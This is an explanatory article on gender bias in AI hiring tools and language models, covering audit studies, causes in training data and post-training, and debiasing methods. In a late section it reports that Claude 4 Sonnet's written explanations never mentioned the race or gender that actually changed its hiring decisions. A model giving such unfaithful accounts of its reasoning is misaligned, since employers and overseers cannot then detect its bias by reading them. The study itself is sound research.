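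*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an earlier study, did find a preference for men in other models. It tested three open models that convert texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job description, without writing an answer. Across nine occupations, men's names came out ahead in 51.9 percent of tests and women's in 11.1 percent, with no significant difference in the rest. These percentages count tests, not applicants, so they don't measure how far a woman's CV fell in the ranking. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the same data to make the results more useful to people outside the field.

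By 2024, researchers had already found a preference for women in chat models. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT score CVs from 0 to 100 and estimated how the scores would affect hiring. Compared with similar white men, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to get the job, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The version published in 2025 covered about 361,000 CVs and five models, and again found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men.

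*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews earlier tests and also concludes that many current models score women higher than men. In one of those tests, which used real anonymised CVs, the bias hardly changed when the researchers altered the content.

A preference for women is gender bias, and a man who loses an interview because of his name has been treated less favourably because of sex. Gao and colleagues also reject bias in either direction. Nobody appears to have chosen the size of this small advantage for women or the jobs in which it applies, though some people might welcome it as compensation for disadvantages elsewhere. Unless its preference depends on the job, Claude 3 Haiku would also favour women applying for jobs that are already mostly female.

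### Age, pay and care

Name-swap tests usually compare a man and a woman with the same work experience. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) instead had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) make up the experience. They asked it to write CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. It wrote 20 CVs for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.92 years less relevant experience. US census data show no such systematic age difference in the workforce.

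The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. So even in this study, whose results are often a better fit for the idea that AI disadvantages women, whether men or women scored higher depended on age.

The effect on the scores was small. Each year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. But a person who asks a chatbot to draft a CV from a name and a job title could get a weaker draft if the name is a woman's. Users normally supply their own work history, and the study didn't test how much of the difference would then remain.

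Salary advice has produced larger differences. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same questions while changing the person described in the prompt. This made almost no difference to the models' scores on a general knowledge test, but their advice on what salary to request in a negotiation showed a pronounced bias. In one example, OpenAI's o3 advised a man applying for a senior medical job in Denver to ask for $400,000 and a woman with the same background to ask for $280,000. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model can give different figures when asked the same question twice, but the researchers also found the bias in their wider comparison.

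A woman who follows a model's advice to ask for a lower salary may get less money even though no employer has discriminated against her. She would have no reason to notice the bias, because a user normally sees only the answer to her own question. A model that rates women's CVs more highly than men's could still advise women to ask for less, so a good result on a hiring test doesn't show that its salary advice is fair.

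The main evidence on care is Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took case notes on 617 people receiving adult social care from a London local authority, made versions in which only the person's gender differed, and had several models summarise them, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, and played down women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable gender difference.

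Councils decide how much help to give partly based on such records, so a summary that makes a woman's needs sound milder could lead to her getting less care. Rickman's study did not measure whether this happens, since no social worker made decisions from the summaries. Gemma and Llama 3 were both open models released in 2024, so a council that had run this test could have picked the better one.

### Why do the studies disagree?

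Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Gao and colleagues gave 13 models the same instruction and the same profiles, and the results ranged from 1.92 points in favour of men to 5.80 points in favour of women. A result for "AI" therefore means little without the name and version of the model.

The results also depend on how a model compares candidates. *FAIRE* (2025) found mostly small differences between women and men when models scored candidates, but much more lopsided results when models ranked them.

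| Model | Average rank, women | Average rank, men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.63 | 1.37 |

If each ranking contained one woman and one man, the average ranks imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first 89 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini put the woman first 75 percent of the time. (GPT-4o's average ranks don't add up to 3, as they should with two candidates, perhaps because of ties.) Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly favoured women when it gave scores but men when it ranked them. A ranking forces the model to put one of two equal candidates first, so a preference too weak to change a score can decide who comes first. This would matter to an employer who interviews only the top few candidates.

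When models compare two CVs side by side, they often prefer whichever comes first or whichever comes second. If a tester always puts the woman's CV in the favoured position, the result will look like bias in favour of women. Testers can avoid this by running every pair in both orders and allowing ties. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects the researchers were trying to measure. Small gaps in older ranking studies may therefore not be gender bias.

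The wording of the question can change the result too. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked the models three different hiring questions about identical CVs, including how qualified the candidate was. It concludes that measuring a model's underlying bias takes several kinds of question, including some that users would rarely ask. Job advertisements can also carry stereotypes into the assessment. The Japanese study describes work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this framing when it assessed candidates.

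Results vary by occupation even within one model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, each in a fast and a slow setting, and found significant gender effects in only five combinations of chatbot, setting and job. For a human resources job, Gemini showed an overall gender effect in the slow setting, while in the fast setting the effect depended on the candidate's race. When researchers test many combinations, a few will look significant by chance, so the weaker of these effects may not be real.

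Names are an imperfect signal of gender because they also suggest ethnicity, age and social class. An, Huang and colleagues found a gap between women and men of 1.4 points for white names but 3.1 points for Black names, since Black women gained 1.7 points and Black men lost 1.4. Two teams could therefore test the same model with different lists of names and report different gaps without either being wrong. Names from another country may produce no gap. *Can AI Judge You?* mentions a study of Indian interview transcripts in which changing names that signalled gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

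### What do the tests show about real hiring?

A name-swap test can show that a name changed a model's answer, because nothing else differed. Keeping everything else the same is also the test's main weakness as a guide to real hiring, where women and men send in different CVs. Women more often have career breaks or part-time jobs because of care duties, and a model that marks these down will disadvantage women even if it ignores names. Amazon's tool reacted to verbs and to the names of clubs and colleges, so a test that changed only first names could have missed the bias.

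The audits described above also tested models directly, not the products that employers buy. A commercial product may hide names from the model, give it different instructions, or combine its score with fixed requirements such as a driving licence. The effect of a one- or two-point score difference depends on the employer's cut-off. It may change nothing if almost every qualified applicant gets an interview, but it could decide many cases when 500 people apply for one job. The tests begin after somebody has applied, so they can't detect bias in who sees a job advertisement on Facebook.

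There is much less public evidence about products in use. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not establish that the discrimination happened. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. But rejected applicants are poorly placed to sue, because they may never learn that an employer used such a tool, as critics told Dastin in 2018.

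### Do people follow a biased recommendation?

Employers and software companies often point out that a person makes the final decision. LinkedIn's vice president for recruitment products told Dastin that he wouldn't trust any AI system to make a hiring decision alone. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices bad recommendations and rejects them.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human review corrects biased AI recommendations by having 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that had no racial preference, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time, so in the worst cases human review mostly did not correct the bias. The experiment concerned race, and the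 participants were not filling real vacancies, so the figure may not carry over to gender or to professional recruiters.

People can also pick up a stereotype without getting any recommendation. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations. Those who picked a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who picked a man. The control group, who saw no such pictures, also gave a lower ideal hiring age for occupations they associated with women. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of the 5.46-year difference may reflect what they already believed. The experiment tested image search rather than a chatbot, but it provides evidence about the people who see stereotyped output, which most studies of such output lack.

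In Austria, the legal dispute was partly about whether advisers would decide for themselves. According to Lopez, the data protection authority banned the system partly because it lacked safeguards against advisers simply following the scores. The authority's other reasons were that the profiling had no basis in legislation and that AMS had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. Eurofound reports that in 2025 the court ruled that the system was not prohibited automated decision-making, because advisers kept full authority to override the score. Lopez also describes researchers' worry that advisers would accept the scores too easily. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* gives a practical reason to expect this. The system could make counselling more efficient only if advisers adopted its classification mostly routinely, because checking every case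 carefully would have saved no time.

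## How do gender stereotypes get into a model?

Most gender stereotypes enter a model through its training data. Later choices, such as what the model should predict or which voice it should have, can strengthen a stereotype or add a new one, so a developer who checks only the data will miss some of the causes.

### Who appears in the data

English web text mentions women about as often as men, at least by one measure. For *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Meta counted words such as "mother", "man" and "person" in 55 languages. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on, female words made up 0.120 percent of the English text and male words 0.115 percent. Averaged over all the languages, female words made up 0.212 percent and male words 0.260 percent. In Spanish, French, Italian and Catalan, male words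 were more common than female words in all three text collections the researchers examined.

*ROBBIE* (2023) found that most of the public datasets it examined had more documents with the English pronoun "he" than with "she". The ratio was 3.78 to 1 for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found that 66 percent of the words in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, occur together with "he" and 44 percent with "she". Part of that gap may come from Spanish text in the Pile, where *he* means "I have".

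Texts about women also differ in content from texts about men. According to *Mind the GAP* (2018), fewer than 15 percent of Wikipedia's biographies were about women at the time, and these were more likely than men's to mention marriage or divorce. Adding more biographies of women would correct the imbalance in numbers, but not the difference in content if the new ones were written the same way.

Online images favour men more strongly than text does. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 categories of people, such as "doctor" or "neighbour", and scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For 685 occupations they could match with US labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, or about 58 and 54 percent men. News text scored about 0 for the same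 occupations, but this score is only roughly comparable because it measures how words go together, not a share of people. A plausible reason for the difference is that a photograph of a doctor usually reveals the doctor's gender, while a sentence may not.

Pictures may also help explain why ChatGPT made women younger than men when it wrote CVs. Guilbeault and colleagues, who found this, also reported that female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model trained on web text, categories of people associated with men were very often also associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers did not compare models trained with and without the age gap in their data, so this is a likely but unproven cause.

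People rarely write down what they take for granted, so some facts are missing from the data. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Counting these phrases alone would wrongly suggest that most nurses are men. The way language models avoid this mistake also explains how they learn stereotypes.

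### How words become numbers

A model calculates with numbers, so it turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The words around "nurse" resemble those around "she", so the two can end up with similar vectors even if the phrase "female nurse" is rare.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

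cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gender association of a word *w* is then

*g*(*w*) = cos(*w*, he) − cos(*w*, she)

If "nurse" had a cosine of 0.25 with "he" and 0.40 with "she", its score would be −0.15, so it would lean female. The sign of bias is this difference, not closeness to "she" in itself, since a word for a person should be fairly close to both pronouns.

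Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this idea to a widely used set of vectors, with 300 numbers per word, that Google had trained on news articles. The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "homemaker", which is where the paper's title comes from. These stereotypes appeared even though professional journalists had written most of the text.

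In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words, for example women's names with words about family. Instead of reaction times, they used the cosine similarity between word vectors trained on web text. They reproduced a range of known human biases, including some harmless ones, such as a preference for flowers over insects.

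Some of the gender associations in the word vectors were accurate. Caliskan told Popular Science, in *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, that the associations for 50 occupations had a 90 percent correlation with official US figures on how many men and women do those jobs. The vectors had captured a fact about the labour market, but this becomes a problem when a system applies that fact to an individual, such as a man who works as a nurse.

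*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* gives good evidence that the text causes the associations. The paper compares vectors trained on American text from different periods over a century. The associations changed along with women's jobs in the census and with events such as the women's movement of the 1960s. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing the bias in a set of vectors back to its sources in the training text.

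### Where gender sits in newer models

The vectors of 2016 gave each word one fixed position. Today's language models start with similar vectors but recalculate them in many layers, using the rest of the sentence, so "nurse" gets a different vector when "his beard" follows.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2 that produce gender bias by switching off internal connections and observing what changed. The connections responsible for bias were concentrated in a few layers, but they changed when the researchers trained the models further, even on material unrelated to bias. Removing them reduced biased outputs but also made the models worse at recognising names and judging whether sentences were grammatical. This makes sense because a model needs information about gender for ordinary tasks, such as working out whether "she" refers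 to Maria or Peter.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reviews similar searches, which also traced bias to internal parts of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models. All of these models are open, and the largest commercial models may differ.

A model can also become more balanced in one part and stay biased in another. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason step by step before answering. This made some of the attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, more balanced, but gender bias remained in the models' internal vectors. The models' written reasoning suggested that their answers improved because they were familiar with the test questions, not because they understood bias.

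In the flower-shop experiments by Chen and colleagues, a sentence that merely mentioned something people associate with women shifted the pronoun probabilities in base models, which have had no post-training. At least some of these associations therefore come from the first stage of training.

### When past decisions are the right answers

A hiring model learns to predict a chosen outcome, called its target. The company would like to predict who will do the job well, but it has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. If it uses past hiring decisions as the target instead, the model learns to reproduce the managers' judgements, including any prejudice in them.

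Medical records can cause the same problem. Doctors often misdiagnose heart attacks in women because the diagnostic criteria fit men's symptoms better, as Ayata (2026) explains in *Gender Bias in AI Systems*. A model that learns from recorded diagnoses would treat a woman whose heart attack went unnoticed as a healthy patient. Collecting more records of this kind would repeat the error.

Deleting the gender field from a hiring model's data may not remove gender bias, because other information can act as a proxy for gender, carrying much of the same signal. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a company, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have taken a career break. The managers ignore career breaks and hire 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women.

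| | Men | Women | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 10 | 40 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 22% |
| No career break | 90 | 60 | 27 + 12 = 39 | 26% |

A model given only career breaks will learn to score people who took them lower, even though the managers ignored breaks. This penalises the ten men with career breaks, whom the managers had treated like any other man. Women will score 24.4 on average and men 25.6, so deleting gender has shrunk the gap from 10 points to 1.2. But a real CV contains many more clues to gender, such as part-time work, colleges and clubs, and a model that combines them can reproduce more of the original gap. This is how Amazon's tool could mark down a "women's chess club captain" without a gender field.

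Word vectors contain proxies too. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67 percent of this association, but almost none of the association between "softball" and "pitcher". A program that used these vectors to match CVs to jobs could therefore place a softball player nearer to a receptionist's job even if her CV didn't state her gender.

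### How a tendency becomes a rule

A model can learn the proportions in its data perfectly and still exaggerate them in its output. Suppose that after "the nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2. If the program chooses between them at random according to these probabilities, it will write "she" 80 percent of the time.

Developers can make the choice more or less predictable with a setting called temperature, *T*. The chance of "she" becomes

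0.8^(1/*T*) / (0.8^(1/*T*) + 0.2^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the chance is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent.

| Setting | How often the model writes "she" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 67% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

The last setting leaves out a fifth of the nurses, although the model has learned nothing false. A low temperature is useful when users want consistent answers, but it can also make those answers more stereotyped.

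Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this kind of exaggeration, known as bias amplification, in software that labels photographs. For each activity, they compared the share of women among the people doing it in the training photos with the share in the software's labels for new photos. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training photos and 84 percent in the labels, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

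Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points in a second dataset about objects. It averaged 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70 percent of the people were of one gender. "Tuning", which was 87.8 percent male in the training photos, became entirely male in the software's predictions. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The software looked for the most likely combination of labels for each photo, so what a person was doing could decide the gender label when the picture gave little evidence of gender.

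Later work on image generators suggests that some of the measured amplification comes from how generated images are compared with training images. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations with the images it was trained on. At first, the generated images seemed to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between women and men than the training images. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images but 10 percent in the generated ones.

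But people who write captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68 percent of the training images of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent of those of male mechanics. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender. When the researchers used only training images whose captions left gender out and resembled the prompts, the amplification fell to 4.35 points. For engineers, the amplification disappeared when the researchers excluded captions that stated gender.

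*Fair Diffusion* (2023) also found that Stable Diffusion did not consistently amplify the bias in its training images. The bias was about the same for coaches and smaller for designers.

A user who types "engineer" still gets a woman in one image out of ten, whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a developer choosing a fix. Adding images captioned "female engineer" might do little for users who type only "engineer".

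### Languages that mark gender

Rowe and colleagues tested 30 European languages, 20 of which mark gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs. A model writing in one of these 20 languages often has to pick a gender even if the user has given no hint.

Models often produce masculine forms of words, partly because these are more common in the training text and partly because they often consist of fewer pieces. Models build longer words out of pieces, and the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so an extra piece tends to make the feminine form less likely.

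Grammar also hides women in the data. Spanish *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents", and the rest of the sentence often doesn't show whether mothers are included. This complicates the counts by Muller and colleagues, since some of the masculine words in their Spanish total may refer to mixed groups.

A model can also learn a general masculine default, in addition to the gender it associates with each word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested whether speech translation systems give each term the gender it most often has in their training data. The systems didn't follow the data term by term, but they did reflect its overall masculine skew. Balancing the examples for a few job titles might therefore leave the general default in place.

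Models trained mainly on English can produce stronger stereotypes in other languages. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared the emotionality that models attribute to women and men with differences found in personality surveys. It used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The value for people was 0.98 in the United States and 0.41 in South Korea. For Claude, prompted in Korean, it was 2.04, about five times the Korean value. The other English-centred models also typically showed differences two to five times the human ones in languages other than English. Part of the excess may arise because the models' answers vary less than people's, which makes *d* larger even when the difference in averages is the same.

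### What human raters add

People directly influence the model during post-training. In the most common method, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), paid raters rank several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If raters prefer stories about female nurses, or answers that avoid gender altogether, the language model will learn to produce them.

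*Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that most of the datasets have limited documentation, so outsiders can't check whether these raters are representative. Their answers can also be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two such datasets and removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The finding isn't specific to gender, but it means that which answers a model learns to treat as harmful can depend on which raters a company keeps.

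The best evidence on gender comes from comparing the same model before and after tuning. The translation and European tests gave mixed results, and neither separates the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of the sample answers and instructions that companies add at the same stage.

### Choices that don't come from data

The makers of Siri, Alexa and Cortana chose feminine voices for them, so changing the training data would not have changed the voices. Ayata summarises research that links these voices to the assistants' tasks, such as scheduling and note-taking, which people have traditionally seen as women's work. Google avoided a gendered name for its assistant.

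A company can reproduce a gender stereotype that no one there believes by choosing whichever voice sells more. In two experiments that Ayata describes, with 180 and 120 participants, people found AI agents with female voices warmer and those with male voices more competent. They were more willing to buy practical products on a male agent's recommendation and products meant for pleasure on a female agent's.

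### When outputs become training data

Text and images made by AI end up on the web, where developers collect material for the next models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how this could affect gender bias. They trained a small version of Qwen 2.5 on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, each starting with the opening words of a real one, and the researchers trained it on those. They repeated this five times.

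After each round of training, the model was tested on identifying professions in real biographies of women and men. The gap score, which is zero if the model does equally well for both in every profession, rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so the training strengthened associations that were already there.

The researchers conclude that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, since the gap score rose to 15.84 while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed (42.14 to 41.97 percent). But by the fourth round, when the gap peaked at 20.37, the knowledge score had dropped to 33.82 percent, which a developer would surely notice. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead, the gap rose to 18.82 in the second round and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. A separate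 test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence showed no lasting rise with the first method.

The experiment makes a feedback loop plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in today's chatbots. The model had only half a billion parameters, and commercial developers mix AI-generated text with human text and filter both. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general decline in quality.

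Stereotypes can also loop back into a model through people. In an experiment with 423 Americans, the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' gender associations more than searching for text did. People whose stereotypes have grown stronger may later write articles or choose job candidates, and their texts and decisions can become training data. A hiring tool can create a shorter loop, because the people it selects this year may become examples of successful applicants in next year's training data.

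### Do male-dominated teams build biased systems?

Ayata argues that uniform teams are less likely to notice bias, and cites figures that put women at 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers worldwide. The argument is common and reasonable, but the figures show only that men build most AI systems, some of which are biased. Nearly all developers also train their models on similar data, which could produce the same bias whoever was on the team.

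*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the two explanations against each other. About 400 engineers, 29 percent of them women, each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from job application details. Most were on a machine-learning course and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly gave each engineer data from either a representative or a skewed sample of people. To measure bias, they ran the programs on applicants who were identical except for gender.

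Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when the data were good. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, or by engineers who scored low on an implicit bias test about gender and careers.

The team's make-up did affect accuracy. Averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs removed more error than averaging those of two men's, because two men's programs tended to make the same errors. Some of the engineers with skewed data also got a reminder about bias, which made their predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Others got both the reminder and a short technical guide. The guide reduced bias for those who understood and followed it, but most did not, and their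 programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

This is much stronger evidence than a workforce statistic, but it has limits. With about 115 women spread over four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between women and men. Cowgill and colleagues also set the task and supplied the data, whereas a team in a company decides what to build, which data to collect and what to test before launch. A woman on such a team might have objected to "I'd blush if I could" long before a UN report did.

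## Can developers remove gender stereotypes from a model?

Developers can make a model's decisions much less biased on a particular task, but no experiment so far has removed gender stereotypes from a model altogether. Some fixes hide an association without deleting it. Others stop working when the task changes, or make the model worse at something else.

### Changing the training data

A developer can start with the training data, for example by adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence about a woman or a man. If a nurse is "she" in 80 sentences and "he" in 20, the copies add 20 sentences with "she" and 80 with "he", so the model sees 100 of each. Swapping is fairly easy in English, where it often means changing a pronoun, but harder in Slovak or Italian, where adjectives and verbs may have to change too. Swapping can also introduce factual errors, for example by describing Marie Curie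 as a man.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually continue training a finished one. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) further trained four open chat models on Panda, a dataset of 95,000 English sentences designed to counter gender and other biases. Before this training, on one of three bias tests, which covers nine kinds of bias, the models preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58 to 62 percent of pairs in languages other than English; 50 percent would mean no preference. The extra training reduced bias on all three tests in nearly all cases. But the models became much worse at answering questions, gave less varied replies, and answered in the wrong language more often.

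### Taking gender out of word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the "homemaker" association, also proposed a way to remove it. Their method subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along a gender direction:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

Here *w* is the word's vector and *g* is a vector of length 1 that points roughly from "she" to "he". Afterwards, "nurse" is equally close to both pronouns.

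The weakness of this method shows up even if each word has only two numbers, the first for gender. Suppose "nurse" is (−0.3, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.3, 0.7) and "carpenter" is (0.3, −0.6). The method sets all the first numbers to zero, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "carpenter". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too.

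Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this happens with real vectors. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a simple program on the treated vectors of 1,000 of these words, then had it guess whether each of the other 4,000 had leaned male or female before treatment. It was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the untreated vectors and 50 percent for random guessing. With a second method of treating the vectors, which tries to confine gender to a single number that developers can then drop, the program was right 96.5 percent of the time.

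This exact fix doesn't carry over to today's chatbots, because they recalculate their vectors for each sentence. But the finding still shows why developers should test a fix on more than the measure of bias it was designed to reduce. The treated vectors did very well on that measure, yet a hiring program using them could still have learned to prefer words that used to lean male.

### Training on preferred answers

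During post-training, developers can give the model pairs of answers to the same request, one that they prefer and one that they reject because it is stereotyped. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses a common method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for gender. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self:

*m* = log(*P*(preferred) / *P*₀(preferred)) − log(*P*(rejected) / *P*₀(rejected))

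*P* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

loss = log(1 + *e*^(−β*m*))

At the start of training, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, *m* rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value used in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the loss falls to 0.626.

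Neplenbroek and colleagues tried DPO with only 1,100 examples. It reduced bias on every test for two of the four models, both from the Aya family, but made their writing less fluent in other languages. Training on the preferred answers alone did not work. *BiasGRPO* (2026) also finds major trade-offs in DPO and in an older alternative. It proposes comparing several answers to the same request and rewarding those that score above the group's average. It reports that this method suits bias reduction better than DPO or the older alternative.

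Fixing one bias can make a model perform worse in other areas. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used a score that rewards both sensible language and an absence of stereotypes. Fixes aimed at stereotypes about professions lowered the models' score on professions by 3.16 points on average, and fixes aimed at race lowered that same score by 3.20.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

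An employer who uses a commercial model usually can't change its internal numbers, but can add an instruction to ignore gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. The models decided whether to interview each candidate, and the researchers changed only the race and gender signalled in each CV. In a simple test, the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

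Then the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The instructions against bias were still in place, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones, but in one selective test Claude 4 Sonnet accepted women 10 to 11 percentage points more often than men.

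It is not clear why the instructions failed. The researchers suspected the passages on diversity in the text from Meta, Facebook's parent company, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. Part of the reason may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. The four open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates in that test, which left little room for a gap. In the realistic version, one of them, Mistral Small, accepted only 40 percent.

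Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's written explanations mentioned either, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

In the Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, telling models to disregard the name and gender completely failed to remove the bias, even without company culture texts. Five models scored 60 CVs under 12 pairs of names, and the CVs got 0.16 points more on a ten-point scale with women's names than with men's. With the instruction, the gap was 0.14 points, which is not a significant change. Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference without the instruction but favoured women with it. The study tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

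Telling a model to avoid bias also relies on its ability to recognise bias. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* that a small Llama 2 model labelled more than 90 percent of unbiased content as biased. Showing a model examples of gender-neutral reasoning may work better than giving it instructions. *DR.GAP* (2025) put such examples in the prompt, which cut one bias score by more than half without making the models less capable. However, that score comes from short multiple-choice questions, and the simple hiring test shows that such a result may be a poor predictor of bias in a realistic task.

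### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. They first ran the model on texts that differed in the person's gender and averaged the activations for women and for men. The difference between the two averages gave them a gender direction, *u*. While the model read a CV, they moved every activation to the midpoint, *b*, between women and men along that direction:

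*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If texts about women average 2 along the direction and texts about men average 6, the midpoint is 4, and activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. The method resembles the one for word vectors, but it works on every word in every layer of the model. It also uses the midpoint instead of zero, because setting activations to zero badly damaged some models.

The researchers did the same for race. In the realistic hiring tests, the edit always reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1. It worked on real CVs even though the directions came from artificial examples. For race, it also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network.

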